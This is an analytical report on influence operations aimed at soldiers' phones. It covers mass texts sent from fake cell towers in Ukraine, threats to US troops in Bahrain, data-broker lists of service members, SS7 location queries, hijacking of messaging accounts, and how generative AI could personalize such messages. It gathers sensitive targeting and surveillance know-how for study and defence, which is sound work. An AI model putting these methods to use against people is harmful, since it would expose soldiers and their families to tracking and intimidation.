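# Personalized AI influence operations aimed at soldiers through their phones

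## What are influence operations against soldiers' phones?

An influence operation against soldiers' phones is an organised attempt to change what enemy troops believe, feel or do by sending messages to the phones and online accounts they use in private life. According to the Associated Press, soldiers, medics and a television journalist, Julia Kirienko, were sheltering near the front line in Avdiivka, a town in eastern Ukraine, on 31 January 2017 when they all got the same text at the same time: "they'll find your bodies when the snow melts". Other senders have promised safety, spread false news about a unit's commander, or posed as a friendly stranger.

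Armies ran influence operations against each other long before mobile phones, usually under the name of psychological operations. NATO's *AJP-10.1*, the alliance's doctrine on information operations, defines these as planned activities that use communication "and other means" to influence the perceptions, attitudes and behaviour of approved audiences, and so to affect political and military objectives. The definition covers both true and false messages, so a warning that a position is surrounded counts whether it is correct or invented.

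A personal device is a phone, tablet or computer that a soldier owns and uses privately, outside the military's control. The content of a personalized message depends on facts about its recipient, such as their name, unit, home address or family. The text in Avdiivka reached personal devices but was not personalized, since everybody got the same words.

### What armies want from the message

NATO planners treat a group's effectiveness as a function of will, understanding and capability. Soldiers have to want to act, understand their situation, and have the means to act. Psychological operations work directly on will and understanding, but only indirectly on capability. For example, a text message may persuade a crew to abandon its gun.

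The demands vary in size. In March 2003, as the United States went to war with Iraq, American radio broadcasts urged Iraqi soldiers to go home, surrender or at least hold their fire, the Los Angeles Times (2003) reported. Holding fire is the smallest of these requests and the hardest to verify, because nobody can count the men who fired late or aimed high. Emails from the same period contained larger demands. Salon (2003), citing Reuters, printed one that promised to protect Iraqis and their families if they gave information on weapons of mass destruction or hampered their use, and threatened "grave personal consequences" if they did not.

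Another aim is to make soldiers distrust their commanders. Under NATO doctrine, planners may try to weaken an adversary's cohesion by questioning the legitimacy of its leaders and its cause. The Associated Press reported that Ukrainian soldiers defending the town of Debaltseve in 2015 got texts that appeared to come from comrades and claimed their unit's commander had deserted. Soldiers may need to believe such a lie for only an hour or two, if they leave a position before they can check it. The law of armed conflict (the international rules on how war may be fought) allows some deceptions of the enemy, called ruses, but forbids perfidy, which is deception that betrays trust in a legal protection.

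### From the leaflet and the loudspeaker to the phone

Leaflets are the crudest of the older methods. A US Army lesson reproduced in Psywarrior's *PSYOP DISSEMINATION* describes them as a means of mass dispersal to hard-to-reach places, and says that billions of them have had "varying degrees of effectiveness". American psychological operations soldiers produced 29 million leaflets during the 1991 Gulf War. *PSYOP in Desert Shield Storm and Urban Freedom* credits the messages of that war, including broadcasts, with persuading about 44 percent of the Iraqi army to desert and more than 87,000 men to surrender. These appear to be the US military's own figures, and weeks of bombing must also have contributed to the desertions and surrenders.

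A loudspeaker team can follow enemy troops as they move and address a single building or trench. *Tactical Psychological Operations* (2005), a Department of the Army manual for these teams, ranks loudspeakers as the most effective medium in high-intensity conflict. Its main example is from Faylaka Island in the Gulf War, where a helicopter crew told stranded Iraqi troops by loudspeaker to form up at the radio tower the next day. 1,405 of them, including a general, did so and surrendered to the marines without a shot being fired. Gunships had escorted the helicopter, which must have helped persuade them. But a loudspeaker team has to come close enough for the enemy to shoot at it, and hills, rain and headwinds weaken the sound. Listeners also have nothing to keep once the broadcast ends.

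The manual's pages on face-to-face conversation are more useful for understanding phones, though. In conversation, a speaker can choose the listener, fit the appeal to that person, watch the reaction and try again. The Department of the Army thought this was potentially the most effective thing its teams did, but saw little use for it in combat because the teams could hardly talk to enemy soldiers until those soldiers had surrendered or changed sides. Phones remove most of that obstacle, since a sender at any distance can write to one named person, read the answer and adjust the next message. But the sender loses the credibility that comes from being seen. The manual lists listeners' ability to judge who is speaking to them as an advantage of conversation, and a soldier who gets a text from an unknown number can't make that judgment.

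The Department of the Army told its teams never to threaten artillery fire or air attack without arranging for somebody to carry it out, because an empty ultimatum damages credibility. Likewise, a sender who threatens soldiers over WhatsApp loses credibility if no attack follows and gains it if missiles do arrive.

A soldier's phone also gives attackers a way to reach family and friends, through contacts, photographs and group chats, which leaflets never did. This is already happening. The Department of the Navy's *EPIC VIGILANCE* (2026), an August 2026 notice to sailors and marines, lists as its first danger threats and harassment aimed at personnel and their families through social media, often with doxxing (publishing someone's private details to expose or frighten them). Other writers predict attacks well beyond what anyone has documented. Brian Michelson, a retired colonel writing for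 CEPA, a policy institute, expects adversaries to lock soldiers out of their bank accounts, invent misconduct allegations against them and alienate their friends with forged posts. In *MICROTARGETING UNMASKED*, Lindsay, Brown and colleagues foresee attackers working through relatives and friends whenever they can't reach the real target. Their scenarios are fictional and come from a two-day workshop in 2022, so they suggest what to watch for but are not evidence of how often it occurs.

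### The five steps of an operation

An operation through the phone breaks down into five steps.

1. Identify the soldier. The sender works out that a person serves in the enemy's forces and, if possible, learns the person's name, unit, number and relatives. Photographs, social media profiles, stolen databases and commercially available data all help.
2. Reach the device. The message may travel as an ordinary text, through a messaging app or social network, by email or as a call. It may also come from a cell-site simulator, a device that poses as a mobile phone mast so that nearby phones connect to it.
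3. Compose the message. The sender picks a threat, a lie, an offer or a friendly greeting, and decides whose name to put on it.
4. Sustain contact. The sender answers replies, builds trust or keeps up the pressure, for days or for months.
5. Obtain an act. The soldier surrenders, leaves a post, hesitates, reveals something, opens a file or agrees to a meeting.

Many operations skip a step. For example, whoever sent the text in Avdiivka did not need to know who the recipients were and did not invite a reply.

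In 2018, researchers at NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research body in Latvia, tested the whole sequence on soldiers of their own side. Privacy International's *Tracking soldiers* describes how they gathered details from Facebook profiles and people-search websites, then used targeted advertisements to draw soldiers to fake pages modelled on those that service members use to keep in touch. The pages promoted closed groups, where the researchers used fake accounts to ask soldiers about their battalions and their work. The centre concluded that an adversary could collect enough personal data to write precise messages and get the chosen soldiers to do what it wanted. The test took place around a military exercise, and troops under fire may be warier, or more tired and easier to fool.

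Ukrainian police are investigating the deaths of 22 soldiers and have identified suspects in 12 of them, according to InternetUA's *Нацполіція розслідує смерть 22 захисників, яких заманювали в пастки через Telegram* (2026). In the pattern police describe, strangers got to know soldiers on the messaging app Telegram, won their trust, kept up a personal correspondence, and then proposed a meeting or sent gifts and parcels. Some of the victims drank something laced with methadone. The strangers' work lay in sustaining contact, and the soldier only had to turn up or open the parcel.

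### Three degrees of targeting

Senders can aim at everyone in an area, at everyone in a unit, or at one named person.

A sender can target an area while knowing almost nothing about the people in it. But the message has to suit every reader, and it also reaches people who are not fighting, such as the medics and the journalist in Avdiivka.

To target a unit, the sender must know where it is and something about its affairs. The story about the runaway commander in Debaltseve could work only on soldiers who served under him. But soldiers in a unit also share rumours, so a few recipients may be enough to spread the story to the rest.

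Influence operations targeted named individuals before smartphones existed. By early 2003, anonymous callers had been phoning an Iraqi general, Abdul Qassab, every day for months, telling him, "give yourself up. You cannot win. You will be saved if you defect." Salon took the callers to be American. A campaign like that needs the right number, someone who speaks the language, and patience, so in 2003 it made sense for generals but not for every private in the Republican Guard.

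An influence operation can target a person without personalizing the message. In April 2026, US personnel in Bahrain received WhatsApp threats that began "Your identities are fully known to our missile units", as Rempfer (2026) reported in *Iran-linked hackers sent menacing texts to US service members*. The senders had individual phone numbers, but the published wording contains no fact about any individual. A message that included the reader's street address would have been fully personalized, and presumably more alarming. Marketers call full personalization microtargeting, which Lindsay and colleagues define as collecting and analysing personal data to create highly specific messages.

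### Generative AI, large language models and deepfakes

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, sound or video on request. A large language model is the kind that writes text and holds conversations. Developers train it on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, then train it further to follow instructions. Given a soldier's name, unit and home town, the model can write a message in the soldier's own language that mentions all three, respond to the soldier's reply, and do the same for a thousand others at once. Other models can imitate a voice from a short recording or put a real face into an invented scene. They can be used to make deepfakes, which show people saying or doing things they did not, such as a commander ordering a retreat.

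Of the five steps, generative AI helps mostly with composing the message and sustaining contact. It also helps to some extent with identifying soldiers, since a model can sort through scraped profiles. It does little to get a message onto a locked-down phone, and it cannot carry out a missile threat. The Department of the Army listed as a drawback of conversation the need for knowledgeable, persuasive speakers, normally people from the country concerned. A language model might replace those speakers. Michelson's forecast for CEPA also rests on saving human labor. He contrasts the thousands of hours of preparation behind past attacks on individual commanders with an automated digital attack that takes milliseconds and costs virtually nothing. But neither the calls to the Iraqi general nor the texts in Debaltseve depended on generative AI, and addressing a soldier by name does not prove that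 a machine wrote the message.

### Influence, espionage and fraud

The same apps also carry espionage, which is aimed at getting information or access, and fraud, which is aimed at getting money. An influence operation aims to change what the soldier believes, feels or does. These categories overlap, because a spy who coaxes a sergeant into describing his battalion has also influenced him. The sender's goal usually determines which label fits best.

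Espionage often begins with contact that seems ordinary. The Department of the Navy's February 2025 notice, *FOREIGN ADVERSARY TARGETING OF UNITED STATES NAVY AND MARINE CORPS PERSONNEL*, describes foreign intelligence officers posing as researchers and headhunters on Facebook, LinkedIn and Indeed. They start with harmless questions, offer unusually high fees for opinion papers, and eventually make veiled requests for classified material. Sometimes operatives don't approach anyone directly. Indian security agencies believe that operatives based in Pakistan used spoofed or compromised Indian numbers to get into 13 or 14 WhatsApp groups of defence, paramilitary and civilian personnel, according to Free Press Journal's *Pakistani Operatives Infiltrate 14 WhatsApp Groups Of Defence, Paramilitary Personnel*.

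In the same February 2025 notice, the Department of the Navy also attributes fraud to the same foreign services. They use fake websites, phishing messages and malicious apps to get financial data and passwords, then keep their access and search the accounts for vulnerabilities. They may well care less about the money than about learning which sailors are in debt.

The three turn up together for practical reasons. Identifying a soldier and reaching the phone takes the same effort whatever comes next, so a list of names and numbers is equally useful to a propagandist, a spy or a thief. Trust or fear created for one purpose can also serve another. A frightened person, for example, is more likely to open an attachment that claims to explain the danger. In April 2026 the Navy Secretary warned of a single campaign that combined influence with hacking. The Department of the Navy's *THREAT AWARENESS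 AND CYBER HYGIENE RECOMMENDATIONS DURING OPERATION EPIC FURY* (2026) describes hostile actors who seek to "psychologically influence" personnel and their families and also to trick them into opening malicious links and files. Attackers can also use a data theft itself to intimidate. The group behind the threats in Bahrain boasted of having personal information on thousands of troops. Some of the numbers it leaked looked incomplete or out of date, but Ensar Seker of the security firm SOC Radar told Rempfer that the accuracy of the whole list mattered less than having enough real entries to identify, contact and intimidate individuals.

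### The wars behind the cases

Most of the documented cases come from the war in Ukraine and the US-Israeli war with Iran. The war in Ukraine began in 2014 with fighting between Ukrainian forces and pro-Russian separatists in the eastern Donbas region and grew into a full-scale Russian invasion in 2022. The war with Iran began on 28 February 2026 with joint US-Israeli strikes that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and Iran responded with missile and drone attacks on Israel and US bases in the region. *Timeline* (2026), by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, records a two-week ceasefire agreed on 8 April, a memorandum of understanding in June and an escalation in July, after which talks stalled. In late November the war was still unresolved, and 23 Americans had died, according to The Delaware Dispatch's *270 days, 23 U.S. dead, 2 carriers* (2026). Less evidence comes from Israel's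 conflict with Hamas, the rivalry between India and Pakistan, and the American campaigns against Iraq in 1991 and 2003.

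## How do adversaries find and reach a soldier's phone?

To message a particular soldier, a sender has to know that the person is a soldier and have a phone number or account that still works. Few sources supply both, so a sender who wants to personalize messages usually has to combine several. For example, a Facebook profile may reveal a soldier's unit but not the phone number, and a purchased list may include the number without showing where its owner is now. A sender who only wants to text everyone in an area can skip this research and imitate the phone network instead.

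### Public social media

Soldiers and their families publish much of this information themselves. The NATO researchers who drew soldiers into fake Facebook groups began with ordinary profiles. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports in *DOD Needs to Address Security Risks of Publicly Accessible Information* (2025) that personal phones, official devices and even ships and aircraft leave digital traces. Anyone who collects enough of them can build a profile that can endanger personnel and their families. To test this, the auditors posed as attackers and found usable information in public places such as family support groups on social media, according to SC Media's *GAO: DoD fails to stop sensitive info leaks online*. Even if a soldier never names his unit online, his mother may reveal it by joining a group for its families.

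Posts can also reveal locations. In July 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, warned that photos and videos posted by troops and journalists could help Iran judge the accuracy of its attacks and plan follow-up strikes (Ynetnews, *US troops may be ordered to surrender phones*, 2026). People sometimes share their location without meaning to post anything. A crew member on a French aircraft carrier in the Mediterranean reportedly gave away the ship's position by logging a run around the deck on a fitness app.

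Contact details are the hardest information to get from social media, since few people publish their phone numbers. A sender can message the account instead, but several platforms put messages from strangers in a separate folder that many users never open. Soldiers are hard to find through social media if neither they nor their families post anything.

### Stolen databases

Hackers can steal unpublished records. In 2017 the Chinese military hacked Equifax, an American credit reporting agency that also trades in personal data, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. Credit records link names to addresses and debts, which would help an adversary decide whether to offer a person money or threaten them. To find soldiers in the records, a thief would have to match them against a list of troops. There is no public evidence that China used the Equifax files to send messages to troops.

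Stolen data also goes out of date as soldiers move, change numbers and leave the service. Some of the numbers leaked by the group behind the Bahrain threats were already old or incomplete.

### Data brokers

Adversaries can often buy personal information about soldiers instead of stealing it. Data brokers are companies that collect, combine and infer personal information to sell it. They get it from public records, code embedded in mobile apps, and businesses that sell data on their customers. *Data Brokers and the Sale of Data on U.S. Military Personnel* (Sherman, Barton and colleagues, 2023) describes a year-long study of what these companies would sell about American soldiers, and to whom. The team, based at Duke University and funded by the US Military Academy at West Point, searched the websites of 533 brokers and found the word "military" 7,728 times. They then approached 12 brokers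 as customers and bought data from three.

The team paid between $0.12 and $0.32 per person for lists of about 5,000 to 15,000 people. Other brokers advertised prices as low as one cent per person for much larger orders. For some purchases, the team used a .asia web domain and an internet address in Singapore to see whether brokers would treat a foreign buyer differently. The three lists it bought this way all included names, home addresses and email addresses.

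| Seller | People on the list | Price per person | Some of the other details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broker 3 | 5,000 service members and veterans in Washington, DC, Maryland and Virginia | $0.32 | Mobile number |
| Broker 4 | 5,000 service members and veterans | $0.12 | Mobile number, age, marital status, estimated home value, interest in gambling |
| Broker 6 | 5,048 service members and veterans in areas including Fort Bragg and Quantico | $0.25 | Net worth, credit rating, religion, number, ages and sexes of children |

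The list from Broker 4 cost about $600 and would give a sender each person's identity, phone number and, for some, a possible weakness. Using an American web domain, the team also bought contact details for 5,000 friends and relatives of military personnel, and a list of 15,000 personnel with tick boxes for 15 health conditions.

Two brokers refused to sell because the team had no website and was not a "verified" company, and one seller of location data excluded military sites. But Broker 4 said it would have to verify the team's identity only if they paid by credit card. They paid by wire transfer instead, and the broker asked nothing. Justin Sherman, who led the project, told The Record that the purchases were "kind of the floor" of what a foreign state could get, since spies can also lie, set up shell companies or hack.

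The lists contained much less military information. They gave a branch of service at most, not a battalion, and a buyer couldn't tell from a home address in Virginia whether the person was now in Bahrain. The study also covered only American brokers and American personnel, so it provides little evidence of how easily someone could buy a similar list of Ukrainian or Israeli soldiers.

US law has changed since the study. The Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act, in force since June 2024, bars data brokers from supplying sensitive data on identifiable Americans to China, Iran, North Korea or Russia, or to entities those countries control. Under the act, a person's military service counts as sensitive data. In February 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the act, sent warning letters to brokers that had offered such information. It warned of penalties of up to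 $53,088 per violation but did not accuse the recipients of selling to an adversary (FTC, 2026).

A separate Justice Department rule took effect in April 2025 and also covers sales to Cuba and Venezuela. *Lawmakers warn data protection rules don't protect key sites* (Tau, 2026) reports that the rule broadly bans selling location data on more than 1,000 American devices to the countries it covers. At 736 listed sites, it bans selling data on even one device. The list includes hundreds of military bases, according to Senator Martin Heinrich's office, but leaves out the White House and the CIA's headquarters. The rule also covers any amount of data that a seller markets as military. One example in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Government-related data* (2025) is a list of "military personnel who like to read", which closely resembles the "military readers" that the Duke team found in brokers'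 advertising.

Both measures are easiest to apply when the seller knows who the buyer is, but some brokers in the Duke study did not ask. Hengesbaugh, a lawyer, wrote in *Thought for the week* around the start of June 2026 that the Justice Department had not publicly announced any enforcement of its rule. He added that an adversary might have bought location data from a reseller outside the United States.

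### Advertising identifiers

The Duke team also found location data for sale but did not buy any. Much of this data comes from the advertising business. A smartphone normally has an advertising identifier, a code that lets advertisers recognise the same device across apps. Apps collect the phone's position and pass it on, often through several intermediaries, to brokers who resell it. Wyden and Harrigan (2026), a Democratic senator and a Republican congressman who have pressed the Pentagon on the subject, describe the identifier as the main way to link location points from different sources to one lasting profile.

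The profile doesn't need to include a name. If a phone is at one house every night and on an air base every day, its location gives a fairly good idea of who owns it. A cluster of such phones at a hotel suggests that a unit has moved in. *US troops are reportedly being targeted using location data, Pentagon says* (Satter, 2026) reports that in 2016 an American defence contractor used commercial data to follow special operations forces from US bases to a sensitive staging post in Syria. Later, journalists at Wired and two German news outlets used billions of coordinates from one broker to trace the movements of people at or around 11 US military and intelligence sites in Germany.

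Adversaries have now exploited commercial location data in a war. In answers sent to Congress on 14 April 2026, CENTCOM (2026) confirmed receiving "multiple threat reports" of adversaries using such data to target or surveil its personnel, but gave no details and named no country. Sherman (2026), in *Iran War Shows Adversaries Can Exploit Big Data, Too*, thinks Iran is the most likely culprit, with China and Russia as the alternatives. He also argues that states gain more from this data than hobbyists or ordinary criminals because they can afford to buy it in bulk and have the computers and analysts to make sense of it.

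By September 2026 the Army, the Air Force, the Navy and Marine Corps, and Special Operations Command had all confirmed that they disable advertising identifiers on the phones they issue. The Air Force had done so only in July. Yet location data from military sites was reportedly still on sale, and Wyden and Harrigan suggested three reasons. The services may have acted too late or incompletely, brokers may be able to recognise a phone by its other characteristics, or the data may come entirely from personal phones. They asked the Pentagon's inspector general to find out which explanation is correct. The last is plausible for the Gulf, where CENTCOM restricts the use of location features but does not forbid personal smartphones. CENTCOM also admits that switching those features off does not always fully disable them.

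An advertising identifier does not include a phone number, so it is more useful for finding soldiers than for messaging them. But advertisers can target phones in a chosen area, and an adversary could in principle use the same service to show a message to troops on a base. The threat reports that CENTCOM described were about tracking, not advertisements.

### Cell-site simulators and the Leer-3

A sender who can get a transmitter near the front doesn't need a list of phone numbers. Mobile phones constantly search for a mast with a good signal and register with it automatically. This can reveal the IMSI, a subscriber number stored on the SIM card. If the mast is a cell-site simulator, its operator can text every phone that has registered. A network uses phone numbers to find the right phone among millions, but a simulator can use the IMSI to address a phone that is already connected to it.

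The operator also controls which sender the phone displays, because the simulator stands in for the network. A text can therefore seem to come from a comrade, as the ones in Debaltseve did. The old second-generation (2G) standard is especially vulnerable because it requires the phone to prove its identity to the network but doesn't require the network to prove its own.

Russia's Leer-3 does this from drones, using three Orlan-10s and a command post on a truck. It suppresses the real masts in an area and takes their place. A drone can carry the false mast over enemy positions while the truck stays behind. Russia first showed the system publicly in October 2015, but it had already appeared in the Donbas that spring or summer.

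The evidence that the Leer-3 sent particular texts is mostly circumstantial. Roman Burko, a co-founder of the Ukrainian investigative group InformNapalm, blamed it for messages received near the town of Shchastia in February 2020. Two weeks later, international monitors flying a small drone spotted a Leer-3 on the outskirts of Luhansk, less than 50 kilometres from Shchastia. It was very unlikely to be Ukrainian, because Ukraine had never bought the system. Heath Hardman, a former US Marine signals analyst, had called the Leer-3 a "pretty plausible" source of earlier texts in the region.

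A cell-site simulator is a poor tool for personalized messages. It collects subscriber numbers rather than names, so the operator must match those numbers to other records before writing to soldiers individually. It also reaches civilians nearby and misses any phone that is switched off or in flight mode.

### SS7 and the tracking of phones in the Gulf

The worldwide phone system can also reveal a soldier's position to someone in another country. Phone networks use a signalling system called SS7 to exchange the information needed to connect calls, deliver texts and serve customers abroad. When an American phone is roaming in Bahrain, its home network has to track which foreign network is serving it, so networks routinely send each other queries about phones.

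Engineers designed SS7 for a small group of operators who trusted one another. Citizen Lab's *Bad Connection* explains that SS7 cannot verify who sent a query. The system now links more than a thousand operators, some of which lease access to outside companies. A spy service with access can query a phone's rough location without hacking the device or alerting its owner.

Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found that operators had been slow to install firewalls that block suspicious queries, and that enforcement was often inadequate. Diameter, the 4G equivalent of SS7, was meant to be safer because it supports encryption and authentication between networks, but operators have largely failed to use these protections. In November 2024, somebody tried to track a well-known company executive through several 3G and 4G networks, switching between the two systems to get around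 defences.

Unlike a simulator, an SS7 query requires the sender to know whose phone to ask about, so it works best with a list. NDTV describes an "SS7 ping" as a silent query that locates a phone or confirms that it is active and roaming. Confirmation alone would help someone with an old list of service members' numbers by showing which still worked and which were now in the Gulf.

In July 2026 the Financial Times reported in *US military smartphones targeted through roaming and ad tech* that networks in the Middle East had fended off a wave of SS7 queries about American phones. The queries came shortly before the US-Israeli attack on Iran in late February and in the first days of the war. The data came from the research project Mobile Surveillance Monitor, and two security experts who reviewed it thought it pointed to a coordinated campaign. Gary Miller of Citizen Lab linked at least some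 of the blocked attempts to an Iranian mobile operator and said the senders were "targeting specific devices". A person familiar with the matter told the newspaper that Gulf officials suspected Iran or its allies of trying to locate US personnel.

Adversaries may also track phones through commercial advertising databases. A US official believed that people linked to Iran had done this in Iraqi Kurdistan, and another source told the Financial Times that the suspected aim was to identify hotels housing American government staff and contractors. Iran and its allied militias hit several hotels during the war, including the Crowne Plaza in Manama, Bahrain, and in some cases injured US personnel and contractors.

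The evidence doesn't establish that the tracking contributed to the strikes. An unnamed US official, who had an obvious interest in playing down a security failure, said that any claim that data tracking had played a significant role in attacks was "a departure from the facts". The experts in the article also said that nobody could attribute particular attacks to digital surveillance without further investigation. Iran had other ways to find a hotel full of Americans, including human spotters and the hotel reviews and Facebook posts that some personnel left during their deployments. The published SS7 data covers attempts that networks blocked, so it doesn't show how many others succeeded. The Financial Times reported no link between the pings and the WhatsApp threats sent to troops in Bahrain.

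### Messaging apps and hijacked accounts

Messaging apps are the simplest way to contact a named soldier. On WhatsApp, anyone who has the soldier's number can start a conversation from anywhere in the world. WhatsApp encrypts messages, so neither the phone company nor the army can read a hostile one in transit and block it.

These apps matter even more at the Ukrainian front. According to *Russia's Cyber Campaign Shifts to Ukraine's Frontlines*, a commentary published by the London defence think tank RUSI about two years into the full-scale invasion, phones there are unlikely to be connected to a mobile network. That makes them hard to track through compromised phone companies or with electronic warfare equipment. But the Ukrainian military relies heavily on apps such as Signal, and Russian intelligence officers probably cannot break the encryption unnoticed, so they try to manipulate the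 soldiers instead.

One method is to infect the whole phone. Russian operatives chat with soldiers on Signal and Telegram to gain their trust, sometimes reusing genuine military communications, and then send them malware disguised as an app the Ukrainian army uses.

The other method targets the soldier's messaging account rather than the phone. Signal, Telegram and WhatsApp let users link a second device, such as a laptop, to their account. One unit affiliated with the Russian military concentrates on tricking soldiers into linking a device that Russian intelligence controls. If a soldier does so, the operators can read new messages as they arrive. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the app treats the operators' device as the soldier's own.

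A soldier's messages may be exposed even if he makes no mistake. Russian military intelligence has given ground troops technical instructions and infrastructure for extracting Signal and Telegram messages from captured phones. A device linked to the soldier's account keeps receiving messages even after his phone is switched off or destroyed. A Ukrainian expert quoted by RUSI said that when the Russians get the phone of a captured or killed soldier, they can read his unit's group chat for another month.

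In all of these cases, RUSI describes the aim as eavesdropping. It reports that investigators traced a lethal strike on Ukraine's 128th Mountain Assault Brigade in November 2023 to a breach of one soldier's Signal account. The same access would also be very useful for an influence operation. Someone who has read a unit's chats for a month knows the nicknames, the quarrels and what the soldiers think of their commander. Linked devices can generally send messages as well as receive them, so an adversary could send a false order or rumour from a friend's real account, in a conversation the soldiers already trust.

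## What has been sent to soldiers in the war in Ukraine?

In the first years of the war in Ukraine, hostile texts went to every phone within range of a fake cell tower. By the spring of 2022, Ukrainians were phoning Russian soldiers and addressing them by name, and within months Ukraine reported Russian threats that included a soldier's tax number and registered address. Ukraine's security service now accuses Russian agents of using fake dating profiles to lure individual soldiers to their deaths. Russian forces were reportedly still sending mass texts, from drones, in 2024.

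### The texts of 2014 to 2017

Some Ukrainian officers received surrender offers by text around the time Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014. They later described them anonymously for the Jamestown Foundation's *Ukraine as Clandestine Testing Ground for Russian Electronic Warfare*, which also records intimidating texts sent during the battles of Ilovaisk (August and September 2014) and Debaltseve (February 2015). Civilians in the combat zones got these intimidating texts too.

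The Associated Press gathered nearly four dozen texts from these years. Many were death threats, sometimes phrased as advice, such as "Leave and you will live". Others were about betrayal, and Roman Chashurin, a tank gunner at Debaltseve, summed them up as "our commanders had betrayed us and we were just cannon fodder". Several drew on allegations that Petro Poroshenko, Ukraine's billionaire president, was enriching himself while soldiers fought.

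Satter's *'You're just meat'* lists a selection of messages with dates and places. The table includes five of them and a text from Business Insider's *Russian-backed separatists are using terrifying text messages to shock adversaries*, about a commander fleeing.

| Date | Place | Text, in translation | What it plays on |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | Debaltseve | "The company commander ran away" | Fear of being left behind |
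| 12 February 2015 | Debaltseve | "Parasha sold us out to the Yanks. Let's go attack Kiev instead!" | Anger at Poroshenko, here under a nickname |
| 6 October 2015 | Shchastia | "Your account was charged 10 hryvnias" | Suspicion that the army is taking soldiers' pay |
| 11 November 2015 | Checkpoint near Luhansk | "Who is robbing your family while you are paid pennies" | Low pay and corrupt leaders |
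| 17 November 2015 | Same checkpoint | "The East won't forgive you and the West won't remember you!" | Guilt |
| 31 January 2017 | Avdiivka | "you're just meat for your commanders" | Distrust of officers |

The most unusual message was a false payment alert. It was for a charge of ten hryvnias, then worth about 50 US cents, as a contribution to the military operation in the Donbas. A soldier who ignored threats might still have read a notice about his own money.

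Viktor Kovalenko, an officer in Ukraine's 40th Infantry Battalion, described the Debaltseve texts in an account quoted by UNIAN, a Ukrainian news agency. He recalled that on 12 February 2015, the day of the Minsk-2 ceasefire agreement, many servicemen got the same text in Russian criminal slang. It accused Poroshenko of betrayal and called for him to be killed. This may well be another version of the "Parasha" text that Satter dates to the same day. Kovalenko also remembered the text about the runaway commander, and noted that it did not name him. The sender therefore needed to know very little about the unit, since the text could have applied to any company in the town.

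The senders made mistakes that helped expose them. Satter found spelling errors typical of Russian speakers writing Ukrainian. Some texts came from impossible numbers, such as 77777, or carried impossible dates, including one in 1995. A working phone network normally supplies a real number and the correct time, so the impossible numbers and dates suggest that the texts never passed through one.

Similar texts kept arriving after 2017. UNIAN reported that in July 2018 soldiers at the village of Krymske got one urging them to turn their offensive towards Kyiv. Texts sent near Shchastia in February 2020 accused Ukrainian soldiers of hiding behind children. Roman Burko attributed these texts to a Leer-3. They were in faulty Ukrainian and did not seem to coincide with any battle, so the Russian operators may have been training.

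### Who sent them

The evidence suggests that Russian or Russian-backed forces used cell-site simulators, but the evidence for which equipment they used is weaker. In 2014 a large Ukrainian phone company investigated the rogue texts and blamed simulators, according to a security specialist who worked on the inquiry and spoke anonymously to the Associated Press. Colonel Serhiy Demydiuk, then head of Ukraine's cyberpolice, said that the Russian side was using fake towers "constantly". *In Ukraine, Russia Weaponizes Fake News to Fight a Real War* (Peterson, 2017) reports that the Ukrainian military found that Russian forces had taken over the local network in Debaltseve with mobile jamming stations.

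InformNapalm investigators published images that appeared to show a Russian Leer-3 near Donetsk, and what they described as leaked Russian military documents about its deployment to the Luhansk region. By late 2018 they had documented at least 12 Russian electronic warfare systems in eastern Ukraine, none of which Ukraine had bought. Russia's Defence Ministry did not answer questions from the Associated Press, and Moscow long denied any direct role in the fighting.

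The Leer-3 can't easily account for the earliest texts, though, because the first known sightings of it in the Donbas were in the spring or summer of 2015, after Crimea, Ilovaisk and Debaltseve. Kovalenko wrote that the attackers at Debaltseve used "portable cell transmitters" and controlled his men's phones for five to ten minutes at a time. An older ground-based simulator could have done this.

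In October 2022, after the full-scale invasion, a Russian military press office said that the Leer-3 could send bulk texts, partly to put "psychological pressure" on Ukrainian troops, Army Recognition reported. The office said the system's main task was finding concentrations of phones. This statement removes most of the doubt about whether Russia uses the Leer-3 to send such texts, but it doesn't prove that Leer-3 crews sent any particular text before 2022.

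### Liam Collins's account of a combined attack

In *ARMY* magazine in August 2018, Colonel Liam Collins of the US Army described a more elaborate use of texts. Soldiers first receive a text saying they are "surrounded and abandoned". Minutes later, their families receive one saying "Your son is killed in action", and often call or text the soldiers. A few minutes after that, the soldiers receive a text telling them to "retreat and live", and artillery then hits the place where the attackers have detected a large group of phones.

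In this sequence, a parent who believes the false death notice will be frightened and try to reach the soldier at once, and the soldier will want to answer. Their calls and texts create radio traffic that could help the attackers find the unit.

Task & Purpose, Business Insider and the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, all repeated this account by quoting the same passage from Collins, so their articles do not corroborate it. Collins had spent a lot of time in Ukraine, but in that passage he gave no date, place, unit or witness and did not say how often this had happened.

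Independent evidence supports several parts of the sequence. The texts to soldiers are thoroughly documented, and the Russian military has acknowledged that it searches for clusters of phones. In Ukrainian News Agency's *Defense Ministry*, Ukrainian officials reported that soldiers in the Donbas were getting texts asking them not to do their duty, and that their families were getting similar ones. The nearest parallel to the death notices is in the Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Today*, which describes texts that gave Ukrainians false information about the losses of the army as a whole, not about a named son. The security service in Lviv traced the texts to Russian text-messaging services.

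The sequence would also have been hard to carry out. A simulator at the front cannot reach a mother in another region, so the attackers would have needed her number and an ordinary way of texting her. Incoming calls tend to fail while a simulator controls a phone, so the attackers would have had to release the soldiers' phones before their families rang. But Kovalenko's account supports the assumption that soldiers would answer. His commanders repeatedly banned phones in the battle zone, and the men often ignored the ban because they badly wanted to talk to their relatives.

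Collins's account is therefore plausible, but he is the only source for the claim that anyone combined all of these steps in a single attack.

### Ukrainian calls to Russian and Belarusian soldiers

In the first weeks of the full-scale invasion, Ukrainian telecom specialists used hacked telephone databases to find the personal numbers of Russian and Belarusian soldiers, then called them and sent them WhatsApp messages. The specialists or their colleagues posted many of the exchanges on YouTube and elsewhere. New Lines' *Inside Ukraine’s Psyops on Russian and Belarusian Soldiers* examined a dozen exchanges and judged that the specialists were almost certainly working with the government's consent.

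In March 2022, someone messaged a Russian officer, Lieutenant Bondarev, insulting him and promising that karma would catch up with him. Bondarev did not ask who was writing or how they had got his number, and replied that it would catch up with the sender first. The sender answered that they hoped Bondarev's side would at least collect his remains. The sender had targeted him individually, but the published exchange contains nothing personal about him except that he was a Russian soldier.

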